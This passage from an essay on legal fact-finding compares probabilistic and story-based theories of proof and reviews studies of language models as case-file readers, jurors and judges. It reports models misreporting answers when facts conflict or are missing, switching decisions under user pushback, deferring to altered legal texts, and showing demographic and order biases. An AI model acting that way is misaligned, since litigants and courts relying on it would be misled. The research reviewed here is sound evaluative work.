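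Allen and Pardo respond by comparing whole explanations. The driver says the light was green and the back injury was old, and the chance that both are true is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, compared with 49% for the pedestrian's account. But Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, argue that the theory does not avoid the conjunction problem, and the example suggests why. In the remaining 42%, one of the two elements is true and the other is false, and the pedestrian should lose there too. A competent defense lawyer would argue each point separately, making the comparison 49% against 51%.

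This leaves a disagreement about whether a defendant should benefit from possibilities that she has not argued, but it is less clear that the disagreement is between plausibility and probability. *Plausibility and probability in juridical proof* suggests that a suitable theory of probability can capture many of the same insights, and Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, sees the two approaches as consistent. Relative plausibility also does not remove the problem of invented numbers. Wittlin (2019), in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, objects that it has no objective way to measure the strength of evidence either. Two jurors can disagree about which explanation is more plausible just as they can disagree about whether the cyclist's ratio is 2 or 10, and with plausibility it may be harder to see where they differ.

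### Stories, and six analyses of one killing

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie came to a similar idea by studying jurors. They proposed that jurors turn the evidence into a story and then look for the verdict that fits it. Prakken, Bex and Mackor (2020) write in *Editors' Review and Introduction* that this research suggests people find it much easier to build such stories from a mass of evidence than to construct separate arguments from each item. Hastie (2019), in *The case for relative plausibility theory*, thinks Allen and Pardo mostly describe jurors' reasoning correctly, but he is less satisfied with their theory as an account of how jurors ought to reason.

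A good story can be false. "She was late, so she ran the light" is easy to believe, and a juror who believes it may forget the shopkeeper. Researchers in AI and law have therefore looked for ways to test stories. *The Hybrid Theory of Stories and Arguments Applied to the Simonshaven Case* (Bex, 2019) combines stories with arguments from the evidence. The cyclist's testimony would support the part of the story about the light, and someone could attack that support by showing that a bus blocked his view. Bart Verheij describes the possible versions of a case in logical formulas and ranks them, with or without numbers. Verheij (2019) applies this method to the Simonshaven case. Others put rival stories into a Bayesian network. *Evaluating Methods for Scenario Reasoning using Bayesian Networks* (van Leeuwen, Verheij and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid tunnel vision.

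Prakken, Bex and Mackor organized a comparison in which six teams or individual researchers analyzed the Simonshaven case, each with a different method. Besides the 74% from the network, the results were:

- Christian Dahlman used a simpler form of Bayesian calculation and found that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.
- Bex compared three stories, with more than 50 arguments, and found the one supporting conviction better than the two supporting acquittal. He also noted that the husband had left some critical questions unanswered.
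- Verheij's analysis put guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but he was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning, not judging the case himself.
- Henry Prakken mapped the arguments for and against each point. This produced no verdict, only a list of disputed issues on which the verdict depended.
- Peter van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor compared scenarios informally, so that lawyers could use the method, and criticized parts of the court's reasoning.

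The comparison cannot show that calculation leads to doubt and stories lead to convictions. The researchers had different aims and chose their own assumptions, none of them had the complete case file, and the organizers say that it was not a controlled experiment. Prakken and colleagues also point out that Dahlman's result might well have been above his threshold for conviction if he had used a different method for the starting probability, one he had helped develop. Nobody can score the methods for accuracy either, because nobody knows for certain who killed the woman.

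The comparison showed what each method leaves vague. Prakken and Bex both lacked a systematic way to express degrees of uncertainty. Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, argues that Prakken's arguments and van Koppen and Mackor's scenarios give no clear account of plausibility, and therefore no clear account of reasonable doubt. The Bayesian researchers could state exactly how much doubt remained, but only by using numbers that another researcher might reasonably reject.

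### Bayes in front of a jury

At Denis Adams's 1995 rape trial in England, the defense tried to get jurors to do the calculation themselves. Adams's DNA matched semen from the attack, and the prosecution's expert put the chance of a match with a random person at 1 in 200 million. Nearly all the other evidence favored Adams. The victim had described a man of 20 to 25, while Adams was 37, and she did not pick him out of a line-up. His former girlfriend gave him an alibi.

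Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* reports that the defense feared the DNA figure would overwhelm this other evidence. Its answer was to put numbers on everything. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the figures offered to the jury as an illustration. The starting odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, and the defense's figure for the DNA was 1 in 20 million. The victim's failure to identify Adams had a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent, and the alibi 0.25 and 0.5. Together these give:

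odds of guilt = 1/200,000 × 20,000,000 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.25/0.5 ≈ 5.6

That is a probability of about 85%, which leaves room for reasonable doubt. But the same calculation gives 98% with the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million, and 36% with 1 in 2 million, which the defense also thought possible. The jury convicted him.

In *Regina v Adams* in 1996, the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and harshly criticized the Bayesian method. It held that jurors weigh evidence by applying "their individual common sense and knowledge of the world", not by a formula. It added that jurors who broadly agreed about a piece of evidence might still choose different numbers for it, and could only settle the difference with an average that reflected nobody's view. The Open University notes that these remarks were not binding, because the appeal had not raised the issue. At the retrial, the defense tried the Bayesian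 approach again and a second jury convicted. The court dismissed the second appeal, calling reliance on such evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment".

The court was probably right that twelve untrained people would struggle, but its solution left them with one enormous number and no method for weighing it against an alibi. People misjudge such numbers even without a formula. A common error is the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a matching person is innocent. Aitken and Taroni illustrate it with a town of 20,000 men, 200 of them miners. The culprit left traces that are found on every miner and nobody else. Only 1% of innocent men carry the traces, yet 199 of the 200 men who carry them are innocent. Aitken and Taroni think lawyers and courts should learn the basics of probability instead of avoiding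 it.

Dutch courts, which have professional judges and no juries, accept likelihood ratios for individual forensic findings. But in 2015 an appeal court in The Hague declined to rely on an expert's Bayesian analysis of an entire case, partly because experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate the probabilities. Other Dutch courts followed, and in 2018 one of them complained that numbers create an appearance of objectivity.

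Mackor agrees with these outcomes but thinks the courts gave the wrong reason for them. The mathematics is sound, and a network can handle connected pieces of evidence, which the 2018 court had denied. She objects that an expert who selects all the evidence and estimates its strength has taken over the judge's job. She proposes that judges first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then build a network themselves with help from a forensic adviser and compare the two. If the results differ, they would look for the mistake in both. Mackor's research group is still studying whether judges can build a sound network, how long it would take them, and how much the adviser would influence the result.

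## Language models weighing a case file

Before a judge can compare two stories or multiply likelihood ratios, somebody has to read the case file and find the passages that matter. That might take an afternoon in the traffic case, but in complex litigation the file can reach ten thousand pages, and lawyers still check testimony against it by hand. LLMs can do this searching and can also give a view on who should win, but the searching is much easier to check.

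### From documents to findings

Stanford Law School's *Detecting Deceptive Behavior in Court Hearings and Cross-Examinations* describes a system under development at CodeX, the school's legal technology center. The system searches the record for passages that support or contradict what a witness said at a hearing, then shows them to a lawyer with the reasoning that connects them. The developers want it to detect false statements, omissions and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, the driver would be paltering if she was asked whether she was in a hurry and replied that she had driven that road for ten years without an accident. The description gives no test results, but research on similar systems shows how they work and where they can make errors.

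A system like this would start by pulling claims out of the traffic file, each with its source, such as "driver, page 41: was in no hurry". *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that LLMs occasionally made up text when extracting the established facts from criminal judgments, especially around special characters and unusual legal terms. Ordinary software can catch an invented quotation by searching for it in the source, but not a bad paraphrase, such as "the driver admitted she was late" when she had said only that her manager was expecting her.

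The next step is to find pairs of claims that conflict. At 20 sentences a page, a ten-thousand-page record has 200,000 sentences and about 20 billion possible pairs, too many for an LLM to compare. *LegalWiz* (2025), which looks for contradictions in artificial legal documents, therefore starts with a filter that keeps only pairs likely to be related. A smaller, faster program labels each remaining pair as a contradiction, an agreement or neither. An LLM then examines the pairs labeled as contradictions and any labeled with 70% confidence or less, and people confirm what it finds.

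The filter can discard a pair of statements that conflict. "I was in no hurry" and "running late, there in five" have almost no words in common. If the filter drops the pair, neither the LLM nor the lawyer compares them, and the output looks just as it would if the driver's story were consistent. The alternative is to give the LLM the whole file at once, but according to the research reviewed in *CLASH* (2026), models lose information in long inputs and often confidently pick one side of a conflict instead of reporting the conflict.

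Finally, the system arranges the claims into a timeline and writes its findings. At this stage it may fill a gap with a plausible guess. Nobody can place the collision to within half a minute, but the timeline has a space for the time, so an LLM might estimate one from the first emergency call. If it writes 6:42:10 p.m., the city's signal log will appear to show what color the light was, even though the time is only an estimate.

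### Contradictions and missing facts

Language models find some types of contradiction far more often than others. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which tested models that are now old, conflicts between two documents were the easiest to find. When a single document contradicted itself, the models detected the contradiction between 0.6% and 45.6% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. In most such tests, researchers plant the contradictions. *CLASH* also searched real policies from a public university and a federal personnel manual, and its researchers confirmed five contradictions that nobody had planted, though it is harder to tell how many it missed.

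Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested how six language models handled contradictory and missing facts in American tax problems. They started with 91 short cases, each with a known correct answer. In one, Alice earned $39,212, she and her husband Bob filed separately, and she owed $6,621. They made 78 versions with a necessary figure removed, such as Alice's income, and 108 with a contradictory sentence added, such as "Alice and Bob file jointly". The models had to give the tax due, or return a blank if the facts did not determine it.

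Four of the models, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, solved 89–97% of the original cases. When the facts contradicted each other, they left the answer blank at most 15% of the time, and 63–76% of the time they gave the answer to the original case without noting any problem. Yet the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions when Sadowski and Chudziak asked them only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent. Anyone using an LLM on a case file should therefore ask it to look for conflicts before asking it for a conclusion.

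The check worked much less well for missing facts than for contradictions. Across all six models, it reported a contradiction in 77% of the cases that had one and in 2.5% of the original cases, a likelihood ratio of about 31. It reported a missing fact in at least 95% of the cases with a figure removed, but also in 80% of the original cases, a ratio of only about 1.2. Those reports on the original cases were partly justified, because the cases leave out details that a strict reader might want, such as a taxpayer's age. But case files always leave something out too, and a system that flags a missing fact every time will not draw the judge's attention to the missing dashcam recording.

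Without the separate check, the models left the answer blank in 27–92% of the cases where a figure was missing, and in the rest they mostly supplied a number the facts didn't support. Qwen3.7-Plus answered "$0" in 47% of them. More reasoning may not fix this. Sadowski and Chudziak cite AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer.

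A contradiction in a tax file is a defect, but contradictions between witnesses are the usual reason for a trial, and a judge does not need software to notice that the driver and the pedestrian disagree. Software would be more useful for finding less obvious conflicts, which are often less clear-cut. The models that caught at least 95% of conflicts between "file jointly" and "file separately" caught only 30–59% of those between "has a child" and "no dependents", which can both be true if the child is grown up. Much conflicting testimony is of this second type. For example, a driver who was late for work may still not have hurried.

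*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test built for environmental law enforcement, comes closer to judging testimony. A model reads a full transcript of questioning and has to identify the answers in which the person conceals something, contradicts an earlier answer, or changes attitude after seeing evidence. If the transcript has no such answers, the model fails if it flags any.

A court also has to reach a decision when the evidence is weak. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, warn that an AI system deciding such a case must apply the burden of proof correctly. If the evidence about the light is evenly balanced, the system should neither guess a color nor refuse to answer. They also doubt that more legal training would help a model with the facts, since statutes don't show whether a particular person was in a particular place at a particular time.

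### The order of the evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, so a fact-finder's conclusion should not depend on which side's evidence came last, but people's conclusions do. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence order also affects the conclusions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an earlier experiment on judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and lay people. Each case had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and the reader rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. About half the time, the reader also had to give a provisional rating after the first block.

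| Who rated, and how | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with provisional rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with provisional rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with provisional rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

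Both people and models gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was larger in GPT-4o than in people, but in GPT-5.2 it was a quarter to a third as large as in people. This is an improvement within two years, and later models may have improved further.

Asking for a provisional rating more than doubled the order effect in both people and GPT-5.2. In GPT-4o it also raised the final rating whichever block came first. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier answer. This matters for any system that records a provisional finding at each stage of working through a file. The order of the stages may be arbitrary, for example if the software opens the documents alphabetically.

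Changing the instructions did not remove the order effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by about 0.4 points. In every version, though, the models had to reply with only a number. A model that could write out its reasoning first might do better, but Bessis and colleagues did not test that.

### Better advocates

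In a trial, the fact-finder receives the evidence along with two lawyers' arguments about what it means. A good judge should be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend too much on which side has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this dependence for LLM judges in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model at different reasoning levels.

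Because they assigned the advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win about half the time before a judge that decides purely on the merits. Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from half:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. p₂ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the same advocate always wins. Population persuadability is the sum of the differences in wins across all pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials.

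Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time on average. For the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 60% to 63%. When the gap between the advocates was widest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The averages slightly overstate the effect because the formula counts every imbalance as persuasion, so even a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 with this number of trials.

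A low population score can be a bad sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest score when its reasoning was set to minimal, but it was hard to persuade because it barely distinguished between the arguments. When Suttle and Lillis presented the same two arguments in the opposite order, it changed its decision in 58% of trials. Reversing the order changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's decision in 16–18% of trials, although without any arguments the model had picked its usual winner at least 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 11%, and much of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

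Anyone who discusses a case with a chatbot risks swaying its decision by disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis first had the models decide without arguments, then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, switched in 11% of cases when it saw the argument on its own, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show this weakness, and changed their decisions in at most 11% of such conversations.

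Some of this persuasion may be legitimate, since a stronger argument ought to win more often. It is hard to tell how much, because people don't agree on which arguments are stronger. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the same argument as stronger in only 100. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest. The experiment had no human judges, who may be just as easy to sway. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that a more persuadable decision-maker, human or artificial, gives a greater advantage to whoever can afford the best advocates.

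These disputes were about law, and the judge models received the facts as settled. They never had to decide whether a witness was lying or mistaken, so the percentages may not apply to a case like the one about the traffic light. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) has the same limit. It found that GPT-4o followed precedent in a simulated appeal, regardless of sympathy for the defendant.

A related weakness could matter more in a case file, which may well contain false documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legal texts with altered dates, exceptions and other details. The models tended to answer from the altered text rather than from what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more. This too was a test of legal rules, but a forged repair receipt for the dashcam would exploit the same tendency.

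### AI jurors

The best-known trial with AI jurors was a demonstration in October 2025, in which law students at the University of North Carolina argued a fictional robbery case before ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The models received the testimony as text during the trial. The victim said that a 17-year-old, Henry Justus, had stood behind him with a menacing stare while another student demanded money. The jurors had to decide whether Justus had shared the robber's intent or was merely there. According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), ChatGPT at first leaned toward conviction because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. After several rounds of discussion, it joined the other two models in voting to acquit.

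Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the trial, had been the defense lawyer in the real case behind it. In that case, a judge convicted quickly and an appeals court affirmed. The models and the judge reached different verdicts, but we can't tell which was right because nobody has independent proof of what the real defendant intended. This was also a single trial, of a case chosen by the lawyer who had lost it. The three models' verdicts may not be independent, since each model read the others' arguments before the final vote.

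In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sexual assault case that Fraser and colleagues had given to human mock jurors in 2023. Across 2,304 responses, the models put the probability of guilt at an average of 64%, compared with 59% for people, but they voted guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means a probability of about 95%, the models' verdicts were arguably closer to what the law requires.

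The models also had biases. Like the human jurors, they were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones, and on defendants facing five allegations instead of one. They also gave higher probabilities of guilt when the victim had reported the assault sooner, which had made little difference to the jurors.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified the act. The statement left the verdict unchanged 68–86% of the time. On average, it led to milder verdicts from five models and harsher ones from the other fifteen, although most of the shifts were small. The models were generally more lenient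 when playing a juror who shared the defendant's background.

Wu notes that most human jurors don't change their minds after the opening of a trial either, but the comparison comes from older research, as no people judged these 500 cases. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, did make a direct comparison. Hundreds of people rated how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, on a ten-point scale. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then predicted the ratings from each person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. Their average errors were 2.5, 3.4 and 2.9 points. A program that gave everyone the group's average rating would have been off by only 2.0. Claude mostly rated the evidence as too weak, and Gemini as too strong. (The title refers to an earlier attempt, in which a model asked to invent a realistic juror produced the main character of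 the television comedy *The Office*.)

Companies already sell simulated juries to trial lawyers. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* describes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who found that the predictions of commercial AI jurors differed widely from human decisions, from each other, and even from one run to the next. This is a serious defect for lawyers preparing for trial, who want to know what real jurors will do. The differences reveal less about how well a model could judge evidence, because a fact-finder should reach the correct conclusion and human jurors may be wrong.

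### Running the case again

There are still good reasons to use an LLM on a case file. It can read every page without getting tired. It can also decide the same case repeatedly with one thing changed, which is impossible with a jury that has already heard the evidence. A court could reverse the order of the evidence, swap the order of the arguments, or replace an eloquent closing speech with a plain summary. If the model then picks a different winner, the judge has a good reason to ignore its choice. As with lie detectors, though, the court would need to see every result, not just the one a party liked.

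Getting the same answer repeatedly is only weak evidence that a model is right, since it can make the same mistake every time. Sadowski and Chudziak ran each tax problem three times and treated any disagreement between the answers as a warning that the facts might conflict. This caught only 11–35% of the contradictions, far fewer than the same model caught when asked directly whether the facts conflicted. Four of the six models ran at a setting that keeps variation low, so more varied reruns might have caught more.

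A system can also read every page without using every page. When it reports that page 41 conflicts with the driver's phone records, a lawyer can check both in a minute, so a false alarm does little harm. A missed contradiction does more, because nobody knows to look for it. A law firm could estimate how many its system misses by planting some contradictions in a copy of the file and counting how many the system finds, although planted ones may be easier to spot than real ones. Giving the same file to a junior lawyer would provide a useful comparison. Sadowski and Chudziak tested no tax lawyers, so their figures do not show whether a person would have missed fewer.

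## Motive, intent and circumstances

Once software or a lawyer has noticed that the driver's message to her manager contradicts her testimony, a court still has to work out what the message shows about her. Her motive is why she acted, and her intent is what she meant to do. Being late might have led her to speed up to beat a changing light, or to drive through a light she knew was red, so the same motive is consistent with either intent.

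Criminal law usually puts more weight on intent than on motive. A prosecutor rarely has to prove why a defendant acted, but for many crimes must prove that the defendant meant to do it or knew the risk. The pedestrian's civil claim for negligence requires neither. He wins if the driver was less careful than a reasonable person would have been and this caused his injury.

Nobody can observe intent, so courts infer it from conduct, relationships and timing. If the car's data recorder shows that the driver accelerated just before the crossing, she may have seen the light changing or thought it was green. If the pedestrian is a neighbor she has been fighting in court for years, a prosecutor might ask whether she hit him on purpose. If she stopped for coffee after sending the message, the message is weaker evidence that she was rushing.

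People consider intent and circumstances when they assign blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares language models' judgments with people's, focusing on whether someone intended a bad outcome, acted voluntarily, foresaw the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. Agreement would show that a model assigns blame as people do, but not that either was right about what the person intended.

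Models and people do seem to judge carelessness similarly. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that the negligence judgments of both depended more on what others normally do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost, the factor economic theories of negligence emphasize. A model like this might judge the driver less harshly if told that everyone runs that light.

### Facts written by the prosecution

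To test whether AI can judge guilt, researchers often give it the facts stated in a court's judgment. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that these statements tend to follow the prosecution's version of events, even when the court acquitted. They collected 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments, including real acquittals, and had models decide each case in three stages: whether the defendant committed the offense with the required state of mind, whether something like self-defense justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for their actions, which insanity could rule out.

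Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, found 84% of the acquitted defendants guilty. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both commercial models from 2025, also did badly, finding 60% and 77% guilty. Some of those defendants may have done what the prosecution alleged, since an acquittal may simply mean that the proof fell short, but a court could not properly have convicted them.

Jeong and Lee then had each model also play a defense lawyer, who attacked the provisional finding at every stage before the model decided again. With the lawyer, Qwen convicted only 17% of the acquitted defendants, but it cleared 31% of the guilty ones, up from 10%. The likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict, calculated as for a lie detector's flag, rose from about 1.07 to 4.1, so Qwen had become better at distinguishing the two groups as well as more lenient. The lawyer helped the commercial models much less, and GPT-4.1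 mini still convicted 58% of the acquitted defendants.

The models were also poor at identifying which stage should have led to an acquittal, and their F1 scores on the Korean cases never exceeded 50 out of 100. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The verdicts cover whole cases, so the test does not separately measure how well a model infers intent.

Seeing similar cases can also push a model toward finding intent. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model weighing intentional injury against negligent homicide, two charges that depend on what the defendant meant to do. The system then showed it the five most similar past cases, all involving intentional injury. The model's next draft chose that charge and no longer mentioned negligent homicide. One example cannot show how often this happens, but the error is serious because other defendants' intentions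 are poor evidence of what this defendant intended.

### Asylum claims

Asylum cases are especially hard to judge. The fact-finder has to decide whether a person fears persecution and has good reason to, based on events in an unfamiliar country and often without documents or other witnesses. Many of the usual signs of honesty are unreliable in these cases. Trauma can leave someone with vivid fragments of memory in no clear order, and a rape survivor may not mention the rape in a first interview with an official. An Ethiopian may give dates in a calendar that runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, which can look like a contradiction. If the claimant speaks through an interpreter, a classifier that counts sensory details is partly measuring the interpreter's choice of words.

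An official may doubt a late refugee claim because someone in real danger would be expected to ask for protection on arrival, but the threat may have arisen later. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (Rehaag, 2026) begins with a Nigerian student who had never called himself gay, even in private, before he came to Canada. He asks about protection only after a cousin sees him entering a gay bar and tells his family, who threaten him.

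In March 2026, Canada closed its refugee tribunal to people who file claims more than a year after first entering the country. An immigration officer now typically decides their cases on paper, with no guaranteed hearing. Rehaag used AI tools, with human checks, to extract the timing and grounds of claims from nearly 29,000 published decisions. About one claim in nine was late, and claims based on gender or sexual orientation were overrepresented among the late ones. Reviewers overturned refusals of late claims more often when the claims were based on gender or sexual orientation than when they were based on other grounds. Late claims on other grounds did somewhat worse on review than prompt ones.

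Delay may therefore be much weaker evidence against some claimants than against others, and a model that gave it the same weight for everyone would treat some unfairly. The evidence for this is indirect. Published decisions may not be typical, and an overturned refusal does not prove that the claimant was telling the truth.

Models may also connect delay with memory rather than honesty. In the mock-jury study of a sexual assault case, they judged guilt more likely after a prompt report, which *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* attributes to how strong they judged the victim's memory to be.

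Poor English can count against an applicant too. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compared how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between applicants for immigration. When people chose, the penalty for broken English was about a third as large as the benefit of a college degree. It was more than three-quarters as large for GPT-4, and slightly larger than the benefit for GPT-3.5. These old models were choosing which applicants to admit rather than judging their honesty, but a similar penalty in an asylum case would fall on many honest people.

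A model may misjudge a claimant because the transcript is missing information or because the model fails to infer something from it. For example, if nobody asked a woman why she did not go to the police, no reader can know her reason, but if that reason would be obvious to anyone from her country, the model has failed to infer it.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures using 400 messages asking for help. Each message is based on a situation that human rights organizations have documented, but doesn't state it outright. In one, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school every morning. A reader who knows that Afghanistan bars girls over twelve from secondary school can work out why she stays at home. People from the relevant regions read 200 of the messages and recognized the situation in 94.5% of them, so the necessary clues were nearly always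 there.

Fifteen models replied to all 400 messages. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded from 1 to 5 how well each model understood the person's situation. The averages ranged from 2.1 for LFM2-24B, an open-weight model, to 4.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Every model scored lower on whether the person could act on its advice, though GPT-6.1 Sol scored only slightly lower, at 4.2. A model may understand that a woman cannot safely approach the police and still advise her to report a crime. If it were judging her asylum claim, it might count her failure to report the crime against her.

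Iranmanesh and colleagues tested advice, not judgments of credibility, and they wrote the messages so that people from the region could fill the gaps. Real transcripts may lack the necessary clues. A tribunal could check this by showing a sample of transcripts to people who know the country. If they cannot explain the claimant's behavior either, somebody needs to ask the claimant, which is difficult when an officer decides from documents alone.

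### When the facts are settled

Circumstances also matter after a court has established what happened, because they can affect what outcome is just. The driver's message is evidence about whether she ran the light. If she admits running it, her reason for hurrying may affect how harshly a criminal court should treat her. Hurrying to see a dying parent would probably justify more leniency than hurrying to a meeting.

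Legal scholars call a judge formalist if she decides by the stated rule and gives little weight to sympathy or the fairness of the result. Legal realists hold that judges often weigh such things, whatever reasons they give in their written opinions. Several experiments have compared how much language models and people weigh them. The researchers supplied the facts, so none of the experiments tested whether a model can judge a witness.

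In *Judge AI*, first posted in January 2025, Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges for a 2016 study. The defendant, a military chief, had supported an army that committed war crimes. The question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes without specifically directing his help toward them. Some judges received a precedent that favored upholding his conviction, and the others one that favored reversing it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

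GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favored conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. With the same precedent and an unsympathetic defendant, every judge upheld the conviction, and GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs. Across all versions, GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. The judges were influenced by sympathy, but precedent had no reliable effect on their decisions.

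Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. Among other models, Gemini 3 Pro ignored sympathy, Llama 4 Scout responded to it, and GPT-4.1 responded to it at one of two settings.

GPT-4o received only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have left out the signs of sympathy. But they describe those signs as being in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

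War crimes appeals are unusual, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a car accident case. A passenger sued the friend who had been driving. An earlier judge had found the facts and valued the passenger's pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the only question was which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann had given the same case to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018.

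In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, which had a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the rest, it was in South Dakota, which used a flexible standard, applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people had lived. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, while 52% of the judges did. The judges' results varied widely between versions.

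| Court and correct answer | Judges correct, passenger more sympathetic | Judges correct, driver more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, cap applies | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming, no cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota, cap applies | 18% | 33% |
| South Dakota, no cap | 54% | 75% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the experimenters thought it applied in 46%. Across all versions, sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5, but with only about eight judges per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. In Wyoming, judges departed from the rule only when it did not help the more sympathetic person, though this pattern could be due to chance.

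The gap between 100% and 52% also exaggerates the difference between the model and the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard had only one right answer, because it lets a court consider where the accident happened and other connections. The judges averaged 77% across the four versions under Wyoming's rule, which leaves much less room for argument.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. Some of the weaker models avoided the cap as the judges did.

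Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and justice more broadly. In six experiments with written scenarios, which produced about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced rules and justice, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference, but asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid.

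Whoever writes the instructions for models like these decides much of the outcome before the model receives the case. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, which describes Katz's research, reports a similar difference in contract disputes. People sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

### Bias or good judgment

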